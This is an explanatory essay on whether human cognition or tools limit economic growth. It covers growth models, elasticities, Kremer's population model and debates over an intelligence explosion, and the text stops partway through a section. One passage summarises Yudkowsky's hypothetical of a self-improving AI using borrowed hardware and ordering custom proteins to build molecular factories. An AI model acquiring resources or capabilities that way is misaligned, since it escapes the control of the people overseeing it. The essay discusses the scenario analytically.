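# Are human minds or tools the bottleneck to economic growth? Two kinds of growth model and the historical evidence that could tell them apart

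## The question and the concepts it needs

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of what an economy produces. The world economy grew by about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, and theories of growth differ on what limits that rate. In some, the limit is human thought, because only so many people can invent, plan and solve problems, and everything else depends on them. In others, thought is one of several limits, and progress depends just as much on better instruments, more energy, new materials and new factories.

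Suppose machines could do all the thinking that people now do. If human thought had been the bottleneck to growth, the world economy might double within months. If it had been only one limit among many, the economy might keep growing at roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about once a generation.

Published forecasts lie nearly that far apart. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what every industry buys from every other, and concludes that a fully automated economy, robots included, would double its physical output roughly every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a world of rapid AI progress in which robots can run whole factories. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in that world, compared with 2.5 percent when no scenario was assumed.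 So people who imagine rather similar machines can still expect very different rates of growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to bottlenecks, which economists see as serious constraints on growth.

### Vinding's two models

The philosopher Magnus Vinding compared the two positions in a 2022 essay. He began with the word "intelligence", which he thought people were using in two senses. The everyday sense is individual cognitive abilities, the sort IQ tests try to measure, and the broader sense is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

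The broader sense comes from computer science. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which Vinding cites, expressed the idea mathematically. Their measure was for a single agent. Vinding stretches the definition by applying it to a whole civilisation together with its equipment, so that the equipment counts as part of what is intelligent. His example is a flight to the moon, which takes a lot of individual cognitive ability but also rockets, fuel and the industries that make them.

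Vinding then asks three questions:

- How much of the ability to achieve goals consists of individual cognitive abilities?
- How much of a bottleneck are those abilities to economic and technological growth?
- How suddenly will machines surpass people in the abilities that matter most for growth?

A supporter of a human-centred model (Vinding's Model 1) answers that cognitive abilities are a very large part and by far the main bottleneck, and that machines will overtake people quite suddenly, perhaps within months or weeks. A supporter of a tool-centred model (his Model 2) answers that cognitive abilities are a modest part and one significant bottleneck among many, and that machines will take decades or even centuries to overtake people. "Tools" here means everything outside human heads that people use to produce or invent, from ploughs and power stations to software.

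Vinding, who finds the tool-centred model more plausible, presents the two models as ends of a spectrum and says that an answer to one question tends to influence the answers to the others. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the answers need not go together, since someone could believe that cognition is a modest part of the ability to achieve goals and that machines will overtake people gradually, yet still expect growth to explode. The question about bottlenecks is the one that economists can express in equations, which requires a few concepts.

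### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate, and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate when growth is slow. At 3 percent, the economy doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, a common threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in a little under three years. An economy that doubled every two months would double six times in a year and become 64 times as large, a growth rate of 6,300 percent. Two predictions of explosive growth may therefore differ more from each other than one of them does from a prediction of 3 percent.

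How the doubling time changes as the economy grows matters even more than its current length. The table follows three imaginary economies that all start at size 1 and reach size 2 in year 20.

| Size of the economy | Exponential growth: year reached | Slowing growth: year reached | Hyperbolic growth: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 76 | 35 |
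| 16 | 80 | 115 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 164 | 38.75 |

Under exponential growth the rate stays constant, so every doubling takes 20 years. In the slowing economy each doubling takes a quarter longer than the one before. Its growth rate is falling, but it isn't stagnating, because the output it adds per year rises from about 0.05 units during its first doubling to about 0.13 during its third.

In the hyperbolic economy, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, from 2.5 percent at size 1 to 5 percent at size 2 and 10 percent at size 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last (20 years, then 10, then 5, and so on). These times add up to 40 years, so the curve (size = 40 / (40 − t), where t is the year) reaches infinity in year 40. No real economy can do that, so something would have to break the pattern before then, but the equation does not show what or when. The pattern is also hard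 to spot early on. In year 10, the exponential economy is slightly larger than the hyperbolic one, at 1.41 against 1.33.

### Productivity and the production of ideas

Some growth comes from more workers and more machines. Economists call the rest growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, the stock of capital (machines, buildings and the like) by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. If capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

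TFP is thus a remainder, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it came from cleverer people, better machines or less waste. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes a similar old puzzle about whether a better computer is like having two old computers or like giving its user more hours in the day. In the first case the gain belongs to the tool, and in the second it belongs to the person. The paper avoids the puzzle by dividing production into tasks and giving machines and people separate productivities at each one, with a third term for everything else. A better computer then raises the productivity of machines at the tasks that computers already do.

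To explain where improvements come from in the first place, growth economists use an idea production function. A common form is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much research adds to it per year. L is the amount of research effort, traditionally the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add to the output of ideas. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only about 41 percent, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.

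The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone and only hard ones remain. The value to watch is 1, though, and not 0. To see why, divide both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ − 1)

If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, then by the time technology has quadrupled, those researchers add twice as much per year as they did at the start, because old ideas help them. But the stock of technology is four times as large, so its growth rate has halved. With constant research effort, whenever φ is below 1, technology keeps improving but at an ever lower percentage rate. If research effort is still constant, growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and hyperbolic when φ is above 1.

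*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same three cases and reports, from earlier work by Bloom and others, that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries therefore takes ever more research effort. In the equation, technology (A) grows at a constant rate when λ times the growth rate of research effort (L) equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, technology that improves by 2 percent a year needs research effort that grows by 1 percent a year.

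Each doubling of research effort produces λ / (1 − φ) doublings of technology, or two in this example. This ratio, the return to research, determines whether progress accelerates if better technology itself supplies the additional researchers, as it might if machines did the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that progress accelerates when the return is above one, because each doubling of research effort then improves technology by more than enough to supply the next doubling. When the return is below one, each round of progress supplies less research effort than the next round needs. A φ below 1 therefore rules out acceleration only while research effort does not grow along with technology.

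The equation includes telescopes, laboratories and chip factories only as part of A. Anyone who thinks that equipment limits research has to add it as a separate input, as Cunningham and colleagues do with the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. It then matters how well more thinking can make up for missing equipment.

### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Butter and margarine have a high σ, since many cooks switch when one gets more expensive. Left and right shoes have a σ of almost zero. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the others can add to output.

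Economist Timothy Taylor's blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not limit its top speed. Economists call such limiting parts weak links, or speak of an O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

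A small calculation shows how hard a weak link can bind. Let output depend on thinking and tools, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. The standard formula then becomes

output = 1 / (1/thinking + 1/tools)

With 2 units of each, output is 1. Doubling the thinking to 4 units raises output to 1.33. Even unlimited thinking can't raise it above 2, because there are still only 2 units of tools. If thinking were one of ten equally important inputs instead of one of two, unlimited thinking would raise output by just 11 percent. If σ were 2, there would be no ceiling in either case, and enough thinking could make up for any shortage of tools.

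The result depends heavily on σ even below 1. Taylor reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 percent. In the formula above, unlimited thinking with a weight of one half doubles output when σ is 0.5. Lowering σ to 0.2 cuts the gain to 19 percent. Whether thinking is "the" bottleneck can therefore depend on the value of σ, which few people in the argument mention.

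A σ below 1 does not rule out explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are complements, but a machine can completely replace a person within any one task. The ceiling remains as long as slowly improving people still do some essential task, and disappears once machines do them all. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

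### Drivers and bottlenecks

Vinding describes the human-centred model as the view that human cognition is the main "driver of, and bottleneck to" progress, which combines two claims. A driver is an input whose improvement accounts for much of past growth. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output now, so that more of it would raise output a lot, while more of any other input would raise it only a little.

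The formula with σ = 0.5 shows that the driver of growth can differ from the bottleneck. If people contribute 10 units of work throughout while tools grow from 1 unit to 10 and then to 100, output rises from 0.9 to 5 and then to 9.1. Tools drove all of that growth, since nothing else changed. They were also the bottleneck at the start, but not by the end, because even an infinite supply of tools could not raise output above 10, whereas doubling human work would raise it from 9.1 to 16.7.

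An input can also be indispensable without being a bottleneck. Vinding is surely right that the world of 1950 would have stopped growing if its combustion engines had suddenly vanished, but when σ is below 1, losing any one input makes output collapse. Whether engines were the bottleneck depends on what would have happened with more of them. Prices give some indication, since bottlenecks are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

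Jones and Tonetti estimate from US data that improving machines drove most past growth in TFP, while the tasks people still perform hold output back because people improve slowly. If they are right, human work could be the bottleneck today even after a long record of progress through better tools.

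## The view that human thinking is the main bottleneck

Some people who hold a human-centred model think the quality of individual minds limits progress, so a machine much cleverer than any person would remove the limit. Others think the number of minds limits progress, so a machine only as clever as an ordinary researcher would remove it if people could make enough copies. These two versions rest on different evidence, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

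### Better minds

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic argument for the quality version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up a single paragraph:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
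3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, because a machine that beats people at design won't necessarily improve on itself by much. Good (1962) had already considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That addresses the machine's motives but not the size of each improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled that gap with his proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times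 as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the original.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons resulting from each neutron in the pile. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons emerge with a delay, and without it, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

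The speed of an explosion depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. An AI that improves itself by rewriting its own software could finish a round quickly, whereas a round that needs a new chip factory takes years. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI improves a great deal using software and borrowed hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to order custom proteins from laboratories by email and build molecular factories with them. Yudkowsky warns that any such story adds many assumptions. One is that a clever enough AI can get new equipment so fast that waiting for it never causes a long delay. Someone who doubts this could accept every step of Good's argument and still expect fairly ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion and a general economic speedup as separate theses.

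The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge came closer to a claim about the economy in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he called the creation of superhuman minds the essence of the matter. Without them, he thought, technology would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this view, if tools keep improving but the minds using them do not, those minds become the limit.

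The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the quality version into a formula, which Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out as follows:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort required to add one more unit of intelligence. Once the machine does most of the design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises just as fast as optimisation power, the machine gains the same amount of intelligence every year and its percentage growth rate falls. Bostrom works out a hyperbolic case in which, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold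 in 17.9 months and would reach infinity at 18 months.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

Supporters of the quality version often point to chimpanzees. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities or gone to the moon. If a fairly modest biological difference had consequences that large, a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might transform the world just as thoroughly. Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that further gains in cognition don't require exponentially more effort. He calls this argument incredibly oversimplified, but says his fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

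The biological premise has some support. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that people differ from other primates mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. In their account, an increase in this capacity alone was enough to produce abilities that look different in kind, such as language and mathematics.

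The usual reply is that culture made the difference. Vinding points out that people today don't seem to have bigger brains than people 20,000 years ago, and that the brains of some earlier groups may have been 15 to 20 percent larger. Yet the economy barely grew then. The difference since then is the stock of knowledge and tools that each generation inherits. The comparison is therefore between a chimpanzee and a whole civilisation, when a fair one would be between a chimpanzee and one human who had grown up without language, teachers or tools.

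Both sides may be right, because an animal needs a certain kind of brain to take part in culture at all. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box from others, but only human children aged three and four learned the three-stage solution. A species that can copy long procedures accurately can build on them instead of starting again each time. If human brains crossed a threshold of this kind, the enormous gain came from crossing it, which a species can do only once. A machine more capable than people would already be past the threshold and would start with the same accumulated knowledge as everyone else. It might still be extremely productive, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives little indication of how much. The information-capacity theory doesn't either, since Cantlon and Piantadosi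 expressly make no claim about differences within a species.

Both camps argue from the fact that human brains have not improved. Vinding thinks that growth without better brains suggests brains weren't holding growth back. Yudkowsky observes that people have never been able to reinvest the proceeds of agriculture, science or computers in larger or faster brains. An AI could, so past growth rates may understate what is possible. Brains could have been the bottleneck all along even though, having never improved, they cannot have driven growth.

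### More minds

The version of this view based on the number of people doesn't require superhuman machines. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives its best-known model, which starts from the observation that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

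Let N be the population, A the level of technology and Y output, and let the amount of land be fixed. Then

Y = A · N^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is Y/N, or A · N^(α − 1), so it rises with technology and falls with population.

Kremer combines this with the theory of Thomas Malthus. As Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, summarise that theory, better technology before industrialisation raised incomes only temporarily and eventually left a larger population that was not much richer. In Kremer's simplest model the adjustment is instantaneous, so income per person never leaves the level ȳ at which population is stable. Setting A · N^(α − 1) equal to ȳ and solving for N gives

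N = (A / ȳ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Population grows 1 / (1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a value Kremer uses, population grows three times as fast, and doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people.

The last assumption is that each person contributes equally to the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = g · N

Here g stands for the inventiveness of the average person. Putting the pieces together,

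growth rate of N = g · N / (1 − α)

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Kremer fitted a line to estimates of world population over the last million years and found that each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The table uses that slope and sets α to two thirds.

| World population (billions) | Growth of technology per year | Growth of population per year | Years until population doubles |
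|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 382 |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.26% | 191 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 95 |
| 2 | 0.35% | 1.05% | 48 |
| 4 | 0.70% | 2.10% | 24 |

N is the number of people who can learn from one another, however slowly, so the model does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people.

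In this model, g and N appear only as a product, so doubling everyone's inventiveness (g) would speed up technology exactly as much as doubling the population (N). In the model, past acceleration came from growth in N, while g stayed roughly constant. Good's argument is about a future in which g grows.

Tools are present too, inside A. The equation for technology is the idea production function with φ equal to 1, so that existing technology makes inventors more productive in exact proportion. Charles Jones objected that this value was arbitrary and probably too high, and Kremer works through the alternatives. With the more general function, population growth is proportional to N raised to the power

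λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

Suppose λ is 1, α is two thirds and φ is 0, so that old ideas don't help people find new ones. The exponent is then two thirds, and growth still accelerates. To stop the acceleration, φ would have to fall to −2, meaning that new ideas get drastically harder to find as technology advances. The loop is this robust because each doubling of technology supports three doublings of the number of inventors.

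### How the loop broke

Population has since stopped growing in step with output. Income per person grows at the growth rate of technology minus (1 − α) times the growth rate of population. To keep income constant, population has to grow faster as technology speeds up, but there is a limit to how fast people can multiply. At 4 billion people, the required population growth in the table is 2.1 percent a year, while the highest rate in Kremer's data is about 2 percent, in the 1960s.

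In Kremer's fuller model, population responds gradually to income, so income rises slowly even during the Malthusian period. At low incomes this speeds up population growth because fewer people die, but beyond a certain income population growth slows because richer people choose to have fewer children. This pattern is called the demographic transition. Economists have proposed several reasons for the choice to have fewer children, including that higher wages mean parents, especially women, give up more pay to raise children, and that parents invest more in education. In the last row of the table, technology grows by 0.7 percent a year, and population grows fast enough to keep income per person from rising. If population growth fell to 1 percent, income per person would rise by nearly 0.4 percent a year, and with a stable population it would rise by the full 0.7 percent. Actual incomes have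 grown much faster than that, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

Progress now raises incomes rather than population, which weakens its feedback to invention. With φ below 1, the growth rate of technology falls as population growth slows, and approaches zero once population stops growing. Rich countries can sustain technology growth for a while by moving a larger share of their people into research. The number-of-minds version is therefore consistent with slower growth after 1960.

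### Machines as researchers

If the loop broke because output stopped turning into inventors, machines that can invent might restore it. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in 2019 and credited most of the good ideas in it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Industrial societies spent their gains on things like tractors, which can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything. AI would let people turn money into researchers again, even if it were not much cleverer than they are. The research would then bring in more money, which would pay for more research.

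Kremer's algebra applies almost unchanged to machine workers. N becomes the number of machine workers, and the yearly cost of owning and running one replaces the subsistence income ȳ. Firms add machines until another one no longer pays for itself, which gives the same relation between N and A as before. There is no demographic transition, because machines have no fertility rate that falls as income rises. The delay is also shorter, because copying a trained program takes far less time than raising and educating a child. Economist Robin Hanson's model of computer emulations of human brains is similar. According to Yudkowsky, it predicts a world economy that doubles within months, without any minds smarter than human ones.

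In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sums up the historical loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas". He thinks the past data fit it reasonably well but ambiguously. If better data showed otherwise, he says, the theoretical case for explosive growth would still stand, though with less support. He bases that case on a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, which found that most growth models imply explosive growth once machines do all the work in both research and the production of goods. Growth would start to accelerate earlier if automation spread faster than it has in the past. Karnofsky also thinks that automating research alone would be enough. Davidson's own forecast was more cautious than the models imply. He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent, but considered a slowdown more likely.

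The formula A · N^α also favours this result because it sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and land, σ, to exactly 1. Scarce land then reduces what an extra worker adds but never puts a ceiling on output. If machine workers need energy, minerals or laboratories that other inputs can't easily replace, σ is below 1 and output has a ceiling again, as in the example of thinking and tools.

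### Explosive growth without one main bottleneck

The commenter who doubted that Vinding's three answers belong together also argued that growth could explode even if the human-centred model is wrong. Even if cognition is a modest part of ability and one bottleneck among many, and machines overtake people only gradually, people are still the one important input that money can't quickly multiply. A new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, and then works perhaps eight hours a day. Machines that matched people would have neither limitation. The commenter expected far more hardware, mines and chip factories, so it would hardly matter if individual chips had stopped improving.

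This argument depends little on how large a part thinking plays in production. Imagine an economy in which machines can make everything that production needs, including more machine workers. If the equipment produces goods equal to its own value every year, its owners reinvest half of them, and a tenth of the equipment wears out, the economy grows by 40 percent a year. That is true whether thinking accounts for nine tenths of the equipment or one tenth. But if the equipment needs ten years to produce goods equal to its own value, reinvesting half the output adds only 5 percent a year, which doesn't cover the wear. Growth therefore depends on how quickly the equipment as a whole can reproduce itself. AI Frontiers' estimate of a physical economy that doubles roughly every year is one estimate of how fast that could be.

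Vinding replied that machines already do much of the work that drives growth, and that they have been taking over tasks for decades while growth rates fell. He also doubted that production could scale up so quickly once efficiency gains run out, because each further expansion gets more expensive. He gave industrial robots, whose numbers rise by about 12 percent a year, as an example of familiar growth. The commenter answered that a technology's growth while it is inferior is a poor guide to its growth after it overtakes its rival, and added that one could hardly have predicted the spread of personal computers from their sales in 1975. Vinding accepted that a sudden switch could happen in principle. But if machines overtake people at one task after another, and firms adopt them at the same pace, there need never be a single moment when everything switches.

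They disagree about how abruptly machines take over the last human tasks and how fast factories can multiply. Neither man's argument requires human thinking to be the main bottleneck. Thinking could also be the main bottleneck without growth exploding. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", people build machines as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, so millions of von Neumanns accomplish only slightly more than one. In the human-centred model, human thinking is the scarce input. Explosive growth also requires that people or machines can multiply the scarce input, and that multiplying it continues to yield substantial gains.

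### Do the returns run out?

Thorstad doubts that self-improvement by machines would keep producing gains. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad thinks using machines as researchers would not help, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. Even a mild decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress.

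Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out accelerating progress, however. If chips improved at a steady pace while research productivity fell by a factor of 18, research effort must have risen by a factor of 18, or a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. That is far above the return of one at which progress accelerates, provided that twice the transistors are worth twice the research effort.

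Thorstad has a separate argument against that proviso, citing work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. How much this weakens the proviso depends on the scale used to measure the gains. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, since an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A supporter of the quality version can still reply, as Yudkowsky does, that all these records come from researchers whose brains never improved. That may be true, but it is only a reason to distrust the old evidence, not a reason to expect that returns will stay high. Thorstad can also accept that a better mind would find more ideas after the easy ones are gone,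 and still object that Good's explosion requires each improvement to lead to the next over a great many rounds. Chalmers supported that requirement with the single example of Turing, who worked at the very start of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful.

The number-of-minds version is easier to defend, because it already assumes that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that Davidson's models assume this too. Kremer used modern growth rates and the long-run population record to calculate a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, which imply a return of two doublings of technology for each doubling of people. That is probably too high, because it compares technology growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent, and the number of researchers has grown faster than the population. If research effort grew by 4 percent a year, the return is only half a doubling.

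Whether one half is enough depends on how much each doubling of technology increases the number of researchers. If machines also produced goods and more machines, and fixed resources such as land still counted for a third of production, each doubling of technology would lead to three doublings of machine workers, as it once did for people. Three times one half is 1.5, so growth would accelerate. If machines only did research and the rest of production stayed the same, each doubling of technology would double output and the research budget only once. The product would be one half, so each round of progress would be smaller than the last.

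## The view that tools set many limits at once

Supporters of the tool-centred model think most of the limits on progress lie outside research. Even if machines did all the thinking, someone or something would still have to dig mines, build power stations and equip laboratories. Each of those jobs needs equipment that other industries have to make first.

### People as one node in a network

Vinding describes the history of technology as the growth of a network of tools in which people are one node. In 20,000 BC the network was tiny and almost nothing improved. By 1500 it included scientific instruments, farm tools and mining equipment, and the existing tools largely determined which new ones people could build. By 2020 machines did a large share of design, calculation, transport and manufacturing. Vinding allows that people may still have been the most important single node in 2020, but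 thinks their relative contribution has been shrinking for centuries.

On this view, self-improvement began long ago, across the whole set of tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding uses an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, and faster chips make those computers better at designing the next generation. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger. A supporter of the human-centred model could reply that hundreds of engineers still worked on each chip, and that their thinking determined how fast the work went. The example shows that a feedback loop need not lead to explosive growth, but it doesn't show what limited growth in this case.

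Vinding also imagines that programmers are the main limit on better software and that a million times as many suddenly become available. He expects hardware production and energy to become the next limits soon afterwards. To raise those limits, the new programmers would have to advance the entire economy, which nearly everyone is already working on. World output and world energy use have grown at similar rates, so Vinding infers that output could hardly grow explosively unless energy production did too, and that this would require an enormous amount of new hardware.

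He therefore expects technology to continue roughly along existing trends even after machines surpass people at every cognitive task, and the limits in manufacturing and energy to become more important. He gives self-improving AI a less than 20 percent chance of making the economy double in under a year. This estimate is compatible with Davidson's for explosive growth by 2100, because an economy growing by 50 percent a year, far above the usual threshold for explosive growth, would still take more than a year and a half to double.

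In an exchange about lions and human dominance, Vinding goes further and calls brains tools as well, so that it is "tools all the way down". But if brains count as tools, the claim that tools limit progress is true by definition and no longer conflicts with the human-centred model.

### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, made a similar case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, other people, books, computers and mathematics. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words and no writing, and could have done little with the gift. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make much the same distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne",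 the wider ability to solve problems using artefacts.

Chollet concludes that people's surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do, so better brains alone would achieve little, much as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output if the rest of the line stays the same. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves but says that improving one part makes another the bottleneck. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts the same within AI development, where adding computing power and AI agents would bring more friction and repetition.

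Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) answers Chollet's essay almost line by line. One of its counterexamples is the board game Go. Human skill at Go depends on teachers and a record of many past games, and no one could recreate it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. A machine may therefore quickly rediscover knowledge that people need a civilisation to accumulate. Go is a favourable case, though, because a computer can play any number of games without interacting with the outside world, whereas it can't learn through self-play how a new alloy corrodes.

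In his reply, Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but without new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI research might then go 50 times as fast. He thinks giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. If he is right, thinking is the scarcer input in AI research, though the same may not be true of research that needs wind tunnels or clinical trials.

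His guesses also depend on how well thinking and computing can replace each other. If σ is 0.5, a 50-fold gain requires a weight of about 98 percent on thinking, and a fivefold gain requires about 80 percent on computing. Those weights add up to more than 100 percent, so both gains can't be possible at that σ. They become possible together at a σ of about 0.9, where the two inputs replace each other fairly well. Chollet's argument about shifting bottlenecks works best if σ is low, so the two men may disagree more about how well the inputs replace each other than about brains.

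### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, also doubt that individual brainpower explains progress. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they compare people to neurons and societies to brains. People copy one another selectively, make small improvements, discover useful things by accident and combine ideas from different sources. Over generations this can produce techniques that nobody could have invented alone and that their users may not understand. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another and how much their ideas and practices vary.

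If that is right, the same person should be more inventive in a larger or more varied society. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reports a study by Winkler and colleagues of US patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and people with the same surname produced more patents in counties whose residents had more diverse backgrounds. Archaeologists have looked for similar effects of population size in much older societies.

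In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the startup founder Flo Crivello argues that this kind of argument underrates individuals. Crivello accepts that civilisation accounts for most of what an ordinary person can do, but thinks that brains are the bottleneck at the frontier of knowledge. Einstein discovered special relativity while working in a patent office, although many professors had more time, more colleagues and better libraries. Newton developed calculus in the countryside during an epidemic. Yet Henrich and Muthukrishna list both calculus and the relativity of time among the many ideas that more than one person reached independently. The ideas needed for these discoveries were already available, so a genius may have made the discovery happen sooner without being indispensable to it.

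Crivello's better evidence is that AI researchers often earned more than a million dollars a year. Such pay suggests that talented people were scarce in that industry, but not that talent limits the whole economy.

The collective-brain thesis counts against the version of the human-centred model that emphasises the quality of minds. It is consistent with the version that emphasises their number, since Kremer's model also makes progress depend on how many people share ideas. Machine researchers would enlarge the collective brain, but a million copies of one program might add much less variety than a million people. Sharing everything instantly could even do harm, because, as Henrich and Muthukrishna explain, a very closely connected population can settle on an inferior solution before anyone has developed a better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of US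 car production in 1900. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

### Inventions made from other inventions

Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil* argues that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Someone has to fell the cedar, mine the graphite and make the paint, and the saws, ships and machines involved have equally complicated histories. Vinding uses the example to argue that growth depends on improvements across a wide range of tools. If many tools stop improving, they hold back the products that depend on them.

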